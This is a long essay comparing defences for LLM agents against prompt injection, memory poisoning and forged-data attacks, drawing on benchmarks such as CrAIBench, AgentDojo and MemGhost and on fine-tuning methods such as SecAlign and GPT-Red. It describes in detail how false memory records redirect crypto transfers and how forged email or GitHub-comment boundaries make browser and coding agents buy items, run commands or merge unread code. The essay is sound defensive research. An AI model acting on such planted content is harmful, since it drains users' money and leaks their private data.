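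Suppose the limit per transaction is 1 ETH, the session cap is 3 ETH and the wallet holds 10 ETH. An attacker who controls the model completely and requests ten transfers gets 3 ETH instead of 10. The clearest advantage of a cap is that it limits the loss even if every other defence has failed. But a false record in the agent's memory may survive into the next session and let the attacker take another 3 ETH, so the owner still has to notice the theft and remove the record.

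Coinbase also keeps the wallet's private key on its own infrastructure, hidden from the model. As with ElizaOS, that doesn't prevent a misdirected payment.

Keys that expire limit the time an attacker has. The NCSC recommends giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time required, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. If an agent's permission to spend lasted one hour, a malicious record planted in its memory couldn't redirect money if it took effect the next day. Renewing the permission would expose the owner again, because the record would still be in the agent's memory.

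Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, lets users allow or block particular recipients. An allow list gives much stronger protection than a block list because an attacker can easily create an address that nobody has blocked. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes another way to limit losses. MetaMask checks every transaction from its agent wallet and covers losses on those it deems safe, up to $10,000 a month, subject to eligibility and other terms. The guarantee compensates the user after a mistake but doesn't prevent one, and its value depends on whether the terms cover an ordinary-looking payment to the wrong person.

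### Who writes the rules?

Critics can object that restriction only moves trust from the model to whoever writes the rules, who may be careless or may not foresee how the agent will use a permission. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that outdated or incomplete allow lists can give agents more access than anyone intended. In one of their examples, an organisation lets an agent write anywhere in its computers' file systems so that the agent can install security updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this.

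Restricting an agent shifts trust to a rule that someone sets before the attacker's text arrives and that the text can't change. Other people can also inspect, test and repair the rule. Anthropic, for instance, limited the web addresses that Claude's page-fetching tool could open, so that an attacker couldn't have Claude put private data into an address and visit it. But the rule allowed links on pages the tool had already fetched. As Willison recounts, Ayush Paul built a site of nested links that led Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer through the links it followed. Anthropic then removed the exception, which closed this route for every later attack, however it was worded.

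Developers can also divide control over an agent's permissions so that no single person can grant it unlimited power. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the data's owner sets a policy limiting what any agent may do, and the person who builds a particular agent can only add restrictions. The platform identifies the agent without relying on anything the model writes, so an agent that has been tricked can't claim a more permissive policy.

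Millstone and colleagues tested the system on simulated versions of two business applications, Jira and ServiceNow, in 3,621 trials. They counted a failure when protected data reached the model or its answer, or when the agent completed a forbidden action. In the main comparison, failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests that the agent fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. The researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of the system, so they have an interest in the result. But they also report the system's failures, including four answers in which the agent reconstructed a protected value it had never received.

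Wallet providers separate the power to spend from the power to change the limits on spending. Coinbase requires a specific permission to modify policies, and a developer can withhold that permission from the agent. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each new rule. This protects the user only if the agent can't read that inbox, and many people want an agent so that it can read their email.

These arrangements protect a rule from tampering but don't ensure that it is the right rule. Millstone and colleagues leave that to a person. A business that regularly pays new suppliers may have good reason to let its agent send money to accounts it has never paid before, but that rule would also allow payments to an attacker's account.

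## The case that a permitted operation can still carry an attack

Patlan's reply to Walters, that role-based defences can't stop a memory injection, rests on three premises:

1. An operation-level limit considers only who is asking and which operation the model has requested.
2. A useful agent needs at least one operation that does harm when its arguments are wrong.
3. An attacker who gets text into the context can change those arguments while the user and the operation stay the same.

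The limit's decision $g(u, o)$ depends only on the user $u$ and the operation $o$, so the limit allows the corrupted call whenever it would have allowed the genuine one.

The first premise is true by definition. A developer can make the second false by removing the dangerous operation. In the 2025 version of their paper, Patlan and colleagues considered a wallet plugin for ElizaOS that could receive funds and report balances but not send anything. They judged this impractical for people who want an agent to trade for them. The third premise is a claim about how models behave, so it needs experimental evidence.

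### False memories in CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark based on AgentDojo, to test agents on cryptocurrency tasks. Most tasks require the agent to read something, such as a file or a list of past transactions, before it acts. As in AgentDojo, a program checks the outcome.

| Domain | User tasks | Attack cases | Style of the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (transfers and other basic operations) | 32 | 64 | Blunt |
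| Trading | 94 | 470 | Persuasive, and plausible across many tasks |
| DAO/NFT (votes and digital collectibles) | 40 | 151 | The most manipulative |
| Total | 166 | 685 | |

The main experiment used the 564 attack cases with multi-step tasks. The researchers delivered the same core text in two ways. For a prompt injection, they put it in data returned by a tool and wrapped it in the most effective wording from AgentDojo, which addresses the model by name. For a memory injection, they put it in a summary of the agent's past actions, under a neutral heading.

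They ran every case under three system prompts: a default prompt with no specific warning, a "secure" prompt with a warning about risky content in the model's memory and in tool results, and a "confirmation" prompt with an instruction to ask the user before any transaction. The attack success rates below combine all three prompts.

| Model | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 82% |
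| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 55% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, almost always ignored injected text in a tool result but followed it 55.1% of the time in a memory. The rate for memory injection was 75% with the default prompt, 51% with the secure prompt and 40% with the confirmation prompt. Across all four models, the confirmation prompt cut the success rate of prompt injection from 53% to 9%, but that of memory injection only from 85% to 49%. Some of this reduction came from agents that stopped doing their tasks. GPT-4o completed 68 of 78 ordinary trading tasks with the default prompt and 11 with the confirmation prompt.

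The comparison probably overstates the danger of memory itself. CrAIBench puts the false record directly into the context, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could get an agent to store the record or whether the agent would load it later. In the one attack log that Patlan and colleagues publish, the record appears in a user message, whereas prompt injections appear in tool results. Part of the gap may come from this difference.

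CrAIBench also tests more than the third premise. Some of its attacks alter an argument or repeat the user's request with different arguments, but others call a different tool, and an operation-level limit could block those. Patlan and colleagues don't report separate results for each kind, and they give no numbers for their claim that tool filtering is ineffective.

Their published log does show how a filter could fail. The user asked GPT-4o to buy ether through a currency exchange tool. Before making the purchase, the agent used the same tool to sell 5 ETH and sent the proceeds to the attacker's account. A filter that removed the exchange tool would also have prevented the user's purchase.

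Patlan and colleagues also tested three planted-text detectors on a GPT-4o agent with the secure prompt. Meta's PromptGuard 2 did best but still missed around half of the memory injections. A detector from the security company ProtectAI missed more. DataSentinel barely improved on having no detector and raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary tasks. Patlan and colleagues suggest that detectors miss these injections because they look for commands, while a false record reads like an account of something the agent has already agreed to do.

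### Newer models and stored records

CrAIBench's models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones with a working mail server. Each agent had an inbox of harmless messages and one email from an attacker, meant to make the agent save a false record to its memory. In a later session, the user asked a question to which that record was relevant. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the record, gave the user no sign that it had, and later behaved differently because of it.

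The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. The researchers therefore used a local imitation of an agent to train a small model, MemGhost, to write such emails. They then tested it on 56 cases they had kept out of its training.

| Model | Success when the agent checks mail on a schedule | Success when the user asks it to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
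| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |

Five handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models do resist cruder attempts. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false record in 98% of the cases in the last column, but it scored low there because it often printed its private reasoning in the reply, which revealed the attack.

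MemGhost's emails also got past other defences. DataSentinel missed 92% of them, and the fine-tuned model Meta-SecAlign saved the false record in 49% of cases. Simply asking the agent to list what it had done was more useful. With GPT-5.4 on the personal agent OpenClaw, this reduced the attack's complete successes from 75% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the record in 68% of cases, so the user would have to read the list and then delete the record.

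Saving a memory is a permitted operation, and here the attacker supplied the content. A limit that always lets an agent write to its memory would not stop these writes. A developer could withdraw that permission while the agent reads outside mail, but the agent could not then remember anything useful from the mail. Zhang and colleagues recommend controls of this general kind, including labels that record where each memory came from and user confirmation for sensitive writes.

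The researchers began with 200 candidate records and kept the 108 that changed the behaviour of an OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.4 when inserted by hand. Their success rates are therefore better evidence of whether an attacker can deliver a harmful record than of how often a false record does harm. The harm could also be bad advice, which involves no payment or other tool call that a limit might block.

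In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents stored the planted content 98% of the time on average but acted on it about 60% of the time. Only the two agent designs that rewrote content before saving it sometimes failed to store it. *InjecMEM* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 76.6% on the memory system MemoryOS after a single interaction.

An attacker also needs a later request that retrieves the false record. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that one kind of memory system retrieved false records for 90–95% of requests close to the attacker's goal, but for only 3–8% of distant ones. Getting the agent to take an action was harder than changing how it answered. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that an earlier, widely discussed result, with success rates above 70% on most datasets, came largely from idealised settings. The rates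 depend heavily on the test, but the attack persisted with newer models.

### Planted data that contains no instruction

Most attacks described so far try to make the model follow the attacker's wishes. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the agent keeps working on the user's task but goes wrong because it mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data, such as the sender of an email or the identifier of a button.

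They divide the data in the context into trusted data $D_T$, which a tool generates, and untrusted data $D_U$, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address belongs to $D_T$ and the body to $D_U$. The attacker can add text $D_A$ only to $D_U$. In an ordinary injection, the model $M$ responds almost as if that text were part of its instructions $I$:

$$M(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx M(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

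In an agent data injection, the model responds almost as if the text were trusted data:

$$M(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx M(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U)).$$

The attack exploits the punctuation that separates one field or record from the next. The attacker writes an email whose body imitates the start of a second email, with a forged sender. A model may read this as two emails, whereas ordinary software would read one because it follows the format exactly. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, as it would in an SQL injection. Models often accepted the wrong punctuation, and even punctuation that a tool had altered to make it harmless.

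Choi and colleagues first asked six models simple questions, such as who had written a comment, about data that contained these forgeries. Attack success rates were high in both formats they tried, JSON (a common format for structured records) and simplified web pages.

| Model | JSON | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
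| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

They then attacked real products. On a test shopping site, they posted a product review that imitated a "read more" button but had the real purchase button's identifier. When a user asked the agent to summarise the reviews, it clicked to see the rest and bought the product. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user's permission to click but didn't say which button. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas because Atlas gives buttons random identifiers, which the attacker couldn't predict.

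Two more attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, the user asked for a fix from the project's maintainer, and the agent ran a command from a stranger's comment on the code-sharing site GitHub because the comment appeared to come from the maintainer. In the other, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. The change's description contained a forged record of the agent reading harmless code, so the agent merged malicious code it had never read. All three agents ask for approval before they run a command, but the request can repeat the agent's mistake. When Claude Code asked for approval, it told the user that the maintainer had suggested the command.

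The users' tasks called for clicking, running a command and merging code, so these cases are close to what the third premise describes, although the researchers staged them and report no thefts. An attacker must also know how the agent formats its data. Choi and colleagues could read the format directly for some products, but had to trick the model into revealing it for others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the problems.

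### Which defences stopped planted data

Choi and colleagues also added 108 agent data injections to AgentDojo and compared them with 935 attacks that planted instructions, using GPT-5.2 for every agent. The planted instructions succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time, depending on the defence, while the data injections succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the same defences. The table combines the researchers' judgement of each type of defence with their test results.

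| Defence | Can it prevent planted data? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model hardening (training the model to separate instructions from data) | No | 49.1%, for GPT-5.2 with no added defence |
| Detector on incoming text (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | No | 50.0% |
| Model that checks whether actions fit the user's request (AlignmentCheck) | No | 45.4% |
| Planning before reading outside data (IsolateGPT) | No | 40.7% |
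| Separate model for reading outside data (CaMeL without policies) | No | 25.0% |
| Rules on tool calls (Progent) | Yes, with a fine-grained policy | 22.2% |
| Data-flow tracking (CaMeL with policies) | Yes, with a fine-grained policy | 23.1% in normal mode, 0% in strict mode |
| Random labels on fields | Yes, but only in formats with labelled fields | 28.7% |
| Removing punctuation from outside text | Yes, with a large loss of utility | Tested only on models, not agents |

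CaMeL splits the agent into two models. One decides which tools to call and never reads raw outside data, while the other reads that data but can't call tools. In the versions with policies, ordinary software also records where each value came from and refuses calls that use that value improperly.

These results count against the simplest version of each side's position. Training probably explains why planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 with no added defence. But that training teaches a model to distinguish instructions from data, and an email's sender and body are both data. Choi and colleagues think developers could extend the training to distinguish trusted from untrusted data, but didn't test this. CrAIBench's fine-tuning experiment, which trained a model on false memories, gives some reason to expect that this would help.

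AlignmentCheck failed for a related reason. It compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and in these attacks the actions fit the request. It flagged 14 of the 108 attacks for human review and identified the planted data as the cause in only one of them.

The defences that examined arguments or their sources did better. Progent more than halved the attack success rate when its policies covered the argument the attacker had changed. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no added defence. Its normal mode let attacks through partly because a bug removed labels from some untrusted values.

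The comparison between the two systems may be slightly unfair to Progent. Some of the attacks can succeed by corrupting the agent's final answer, for instance by adding a false transaction to a list the user wants totalled. A rule on tool calls can't catch that, but Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer as well.

### Private data in an ordinary call

An attacker can also change what the agent sends without changing the operation or its recipient. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave models an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call that would prepare a product offer. The models could see these details but were not authorized to pass them on. In most sessions, a memo claimed that the offer required these details. The researchers ran each combination of six levels of pressure and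 four levels of privacy rule once on each of five models, for 120 sessions in total.

In 60 of these sessions, the model copied at least one of the four private details into the arguments, and in those 60 it copied an average of 3.25. A stated privacy rule helped, but models still disclosed details in 40 of the 90 sessions that had one. Under the strictest rule, which explicitly took priority over any memo, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, while the three Claude models disclosed details in 8 of 18 sessions.

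Checking whether the agent may use the tool couldn't have prevented this, because the tool and the task were both legitimate. Dong and colleagues write permission as $\text{allow}(s, d, p, r, f)$, where $d$ is a piece of data, $s$ its source, $p$ the purpose of the call, $r$ the recipient and $f$ the field that would contain the data. None of these five appears in $g(u, o)$. An agent might be allowed to use someone's occupation to route a support request but not to send that occupation to a marketing service.

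The experiment is small, and its software captured the calls without sending them. It also doesn't show how much the memos mattered, because the researchers don't report how disclosures varied with pressure. At the lowest level of pressure there was no memo, only empty fields for the details, and some models may have filled in the fields simply because they were there.

### The reply that the limits were too coarse

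Developers who favour restriction can accept all of these results and reply that the limits were badly drawn. The conclusion holds for $g(u, o)$, but a rule $g(u, o, a)$ that also examines the call's arguments $a$ receives different inputs for the genuine call and the corrupted one, so it can refuse the corrupted one.

The researchers' own work supports this reply. Patlan and colleagues concede the point for lists of approved addresses, and Choi and colleagues found that only a strict data-flow limit stopped every planted-data attack. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that checks each argument's source, purpose and destination before the agent makes a call. In two small trials, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. However, it recognises only exact copies and a few registered transformations of the protected data. Operation-level limits also still help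 prevent actions that the agent never needs to take.

But anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that a short list of approved actions removes most of the risk. The developer now also needs rules about which values are acceptable and where they may come from. Choi and colleagues say that such rules take a lot of work to write and maintain for agents with many tools, and that they know of no practical way to generate them automatically with high accuracy.

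A rule that permits the agent to install software can't by itself distinguish the maintainer's suggestion from the stranger's forged GitHub comment. Ordinary software could identify the real author from GitHub's data despite the forgery. But it would also need a record of which comment the model took the command from, so the agent would have to track the source of every value it uses.

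## The case for fine-tuning the model to ignore planted content

Some payment decisions depend on understanding the documents involved. Suppose the plumber's invoice asks for payment to an account in another country, although the plumber has used the same local account for two years. A careful bookkeeper would ring the plumber before paying. An allow list would refuse the payment, but it would also refuse a payment to an honest plumber who had changed banks. Distinguishing an honest change from fraud requires reading the invoice, the earlier correspondence and the user's request together, and the model is the only part of the agent that can do this.

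Supporters of fine-tuning argue that a better-trained model could reject payments that don't fit the request and still make all the others. Developers wouldn't have to remove tools or predict which recipients a user will need. Every agent running on the model would get the protection, even if its developer never wrote a rule. Patlan and colleagues call for "fiduciarily responsible language models", which would weigh a transaction as an auditor or finance officer does. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that filters outside the model can be brittle and leave the root cause in place, because the model still confuses trusted instructions with untrusted data.

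Even a well-trained model can detect a wrong account number only if the number conflicts with something else in its context, and a new plumber's first invoice may come with nothing to compare it to. Training can also teach the model the wrong lesson, as one leading method did at first.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the usual single string with two inputs, one for the instruction and one for the data, which a small program called the front end combines. The front end puts markers between them, using reserved tokens that never occur in ordinary text. It also deletes any copies of those markers from the data, and repeats the search until it finds none, since deleting one copy might create another. An attacker who controls the data therefore can't write a real marker.

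The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues started from a public dataset in which each example has an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. They left half of the examples unchanged. In about a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they put a fake answer and fake markers before the added instruction, imitating a common trick meant to make a model act as if it has finished its first task. In every example, they trained the model to answer the original instruction.

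The tests used two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama and Mistral. Before training, handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time, and after it none succeeded more than 2% of the time. Near-copies of the markers, which the filter let through, worked in at most 1% of cases. The quality of ordinary answers barely changed. Attacks that a program had optimised for each case succeeded much more often than the handwritten ones.

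In StruQ, ordinary code enforces the separation between instructions and data until the text enters the model. After that, the separation depends on what the model has learned, so StruQ doesn't refute David C's argument that nothing inside a language model separates the two.

### Teaching the model which answer to prefer

StruQ trains the model only on good answers. If $x$ is the input with the planted text and $y_w$ is the good answer, training minimises

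$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x).$$

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that training a model only on good answers gives partial protection. A model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write $V^L$ different answers of length $L$, so making one good answer more likely takes little probability away from any particular bad one, including the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore shows the model both the good answer and the attacker's, and trains it to prefer the good one.

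In one of their training pairs, the instruction is to write a Python function for the task described in the data, and that task is to determine whether a number is prime. The researchers then add an unrelated question, whether dinosaurs exist, to the data. The good answer, $y_w$, is the Python function, and the bad answer, $y_l$, is that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to write or label anything, because the planted question comes from another example in the dataset and the bad answer is that example's correct answer.

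SecAlign learns from such pairs by direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training models on people's preferences. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is how much training has changed the log probability of answer $y$. The model in training gives that answer with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and a frozen copy from before the training gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in log probability.

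At the start the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then leaves the probability of the Python function unchanged but lowers the log probability of the dinosaur answer by 30. The input to $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times [0 - (-30)] = 3$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(3) \approx 0.05$. Further changes would reduce the loss very little, which helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

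In an experiment on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the bad answers to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to as little as −300 without affecting the good ones. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against any of the five models that Chen and colleagues trained with SecAlign, and optimised attacks succeeded much less often than against StruQ. The training also took little compute, changing less than 0.5% of each model's weights and running on four graphics processors.

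However, most of these tests measured only whether an attacker could make the model print a particular word while answering a single question. SecAlign had a serious flaw when used in agents, which have to choose tools over many steps.

### How SecAlign disabled agents, and the repair

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, and tested it on AgentDojo. The share of tasks the model completed without an attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's context, the last instruction is often the user's request. In one case, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and a model trained this way returned nothing.

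The researchers put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data, so the model could no longer tell from position which instruction to ignore. They also had the original model write the good and bad answers instead of taking them from an old dataset, because training on another model's answers had taught it that model's style along with the defence.

| Measure, for Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
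|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Utility under attack, AgentDojo | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| Attack success rate, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Benign utility, WASP (web browsing) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success rate, InjecAgent (tool use) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence for the defense, because the agent could barely do anything. The self-written answers and the new positions both mattered. With self-written answers but the old positions, benign utility was only 15.5%. With the new positions but answers from GPT-5, benign utility was 57.7% and the attack success rate was 7.7%.

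Only Llama 3.3 showed the large gain in utility over the undefended model. Before the training, it often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is probably more typical. Training reduced its attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.2% and its benign utility from 89.7% to 87.6%.

This kind of training improved a Llama model's ability to paraphrase commands, which depends on telling a command from a piece of text to work on. Chen and colleagues tested this skill to check whether the training had left the model unable to handle text that resembles an instruction. The undefended model paraphrased 19.8% of the commands correctly, and the trained one 78.9%.

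Meta-SecAlign assumes that trusted text has already been identified and that the agent labels it correctly. The researchers say it offers no protection where the agent has to identify that text itself. This is a large gap for an agent with a shared memory, where a stranger's message and an administrator's order may have the same label.

### An order of authority among instructions

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish two kinds of text, but a commercial product has more. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to rank them by priority. The developer's system message comes first, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier outputs and tool results.

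The model should still follow some lower-ranked instructions. If a developer sets up a car sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. The researchers call such an instruction "aligned". To create examples, they had a model split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions. They placed these at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.

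A misaligned instruction conflicts with a higher-priority one or has nothing to do with it. The researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen such an instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. They used an attacking model to produce planted text for the training. They trained this attacker with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, and rewarded it whenever it confused the target model.

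Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore planted content. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack they had deliberately left out of the training, including text planted in the results of tools other than the browser. This suggests the model had learned something more general than a list of attacks. The model also became more likely to refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers expected powerful attacks to still work.

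*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking into five levels and adapts the type of preference loss used in SecAlign so that violations near the top count as more severe.

The rule about tool results is harder to apply to a payment than to a web search. The plumber's invoice is a tool result, and it contains a request to send £240 to a certain account. The model should use that account number, because the user asked it to pay the bill, but should ignore a line in the same invoice requesting a second transfer. Both requests come from the same source, so the model can't use a ranking of sources to decide which parts of the invoice the user wanted it to act on.

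A ranking can also do harm when software mislabels text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more weight to text with a privileged label, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement. If an agent's program loads stored history as part of the user's message, a forged record gets the user's authority, and a model that has learned the ranking well may be more likely to follow that record.

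### Training against an automated attacker

The planted text in StruQ and SecAlign is simple and fixed. Real attackers look for whatever works. Adversarial training tries to account for this by training the model $\theta$ on the most damaging attack available:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{a \in C_i} \; \ell_\theta(a, y_i).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $C_i$ is the set of versions of example $i$ that an attacker could make, $y_i$ is the target behaviour and $\ell_\theta$ is the loss. Finding the true maximum for a language model would take far too long, so developers search for strong attacks and train on those. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes combining automated attacks with training as common practice in industry and research.

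Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted content. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the developers generated many realistic conversations involving different tools and made-up private data. They then ran automated attacks and kept thousands of planted texts that made the model try to leak the data. To get examples of good behaviour, they gave the model an explicit warning, collected its responses to the same attacks, and kept those in which it ignored the attacker and did the user's task. They fine-tuned Gemini on these responses and added reinforcement learning.

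The developers used an email tool in training and kept a calendar tool for testing, to check that the model wasn't learning to protect only one tool. Compared with Gemini 2.0, attack success fell by about 47% on average across both tools and three automated attack methods. Fine-tuning may not account for the whole drop, since Gemini 2.5 was also a different and more capable model. The developers report no unacceptable loss of general ability, but they expect determined attackers to succeed sometimes and describe the training as one layer of defense among several.

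OpenAI has gone further by training the attacker and the defender together. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that collections of past attacks are small, so a model trained on them can learn to resist their patterns but remain vulnerable to others. Their attacking model, GPT-Red, has to keep finding new attacks.

In each round, the software picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as sending out a secret key or deleting files. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. Once it submits a final version, the software checks that the attack is within the permitted limits, inserts it into the defender's task and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The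 defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. Both models then update, and the next round is harder for each.

Wallace and colleagues say this was the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI used earlier versions of the attacker to train every production model from GPT-5.2 onwards, and GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's work from 2025 as an example of the more common approach, in which developers reward a model for resisting attacks from human testers, other models or real use. They consider robustness "far from solved".

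In the tests by Choi and colleagues, however, GPT-5.2 resisted planted instructions far better than planted data. Supporters of fine-tuning therefore need evidence that a model can learn to notice planted data, such as a wrong recipient, as well as to resist planted commands.

### Fine-tuning on false memories

Patlan and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, training a model to resist the false memories that warnings and detectors had failed to stop. They used Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They took 2,199 blockchain-related requests from APIGen, a public dataset of requests and matching tool calls, and added a false memory to each. They then mixed in 3,000 ordinary requests with no attack.

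For every example, GPT-4o wrote a short line of reasoning that led to the correct tool call. In the published example, the user wants a small chart of the bitcoin price. The false memory contains an instruction to use a storage tool that would send the chart to an outside address. The reasoning explains why the charting tool is the right one and why calling other tools could leak data, and the target output is the call the user asked for.

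The fine-tuned model was tested on 31 single-step tasks from CrAIBench with 121 memory injections and compared with the original model, which was run both with and without a security warning.

| Version of Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9% | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| With a security warning in the prompt | 83.9% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
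| Fine-tuned | 87.1% | 85.1% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning cut successful attacks from 103 to 2 out of 121 and nearly doubled the number of user tasks the agent completed. The warning stopped about a third of the successful attacks, but it also cut the number of completed user tasks by more than half. The original model's last two figures add up to more than 100% because an agent can carry out both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. The rise in benign utility is only one extra task out of 31, so it means little.

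When the researchers left the reasoning out of the training examples, the attack success rate fell only to about 8.3%. Training on attacked examples alone made the model resist the attacks, but its benign utility dropped to around 80%.

This is good evidence that training can help against false memories, and training worked much better than any detector or warning in the same paper. But the evidence comes from one small model on single-step tasks, which CrAIBench includes mainly so that small models can attempt them. The attacks predate the defence, and nobody revised them to get past it. The training data and the test both concern cryptocurrency. Patlan and colleagues believe the method would work in other fields, given a description of the agent's tools, memory and safety policies, but they didn't try it.

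It is also unclear what the model learned. The published example involves an unwanted tool, which an operation-level limit could have blocked, and the results don't give a separate figure for how often the model corrected a changed recipient. The researchers also don't report any tasks in which the agent needed a genuine memory. A model that had learned to ignore its memory might have scored just as well, but it would be useless to a DAO that wants its agent to remember last week's vote. SecAlign's trouble with the last instruction shows how easily a model can learn this kind of shortcut.

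The experiment doesn't test privilege restriction, so it can't show that training is the better defence. A list of approved recipients might have stopped many of the same attacks without training. The researchers don't propose training alone, and their conclusion repeats the call for memory integrity and isolation.

### Training an agent to use less power

Fine-tuning can also teach a model some of the restraint that developers otherwise impose through external controls. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that choose a more powerful tool than they need, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent might read a calendar with a tool that opens the user's entire workspace when a narrower tool would do. If someone later misleads that agent, it can do more damage.

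They built 544 simulated scenarios in fields such as healthcare, coding and government. Each scenario offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which could complete the task alone. The first call to a low-privilege tool always failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a violation if the agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had an untried low-privilege one.

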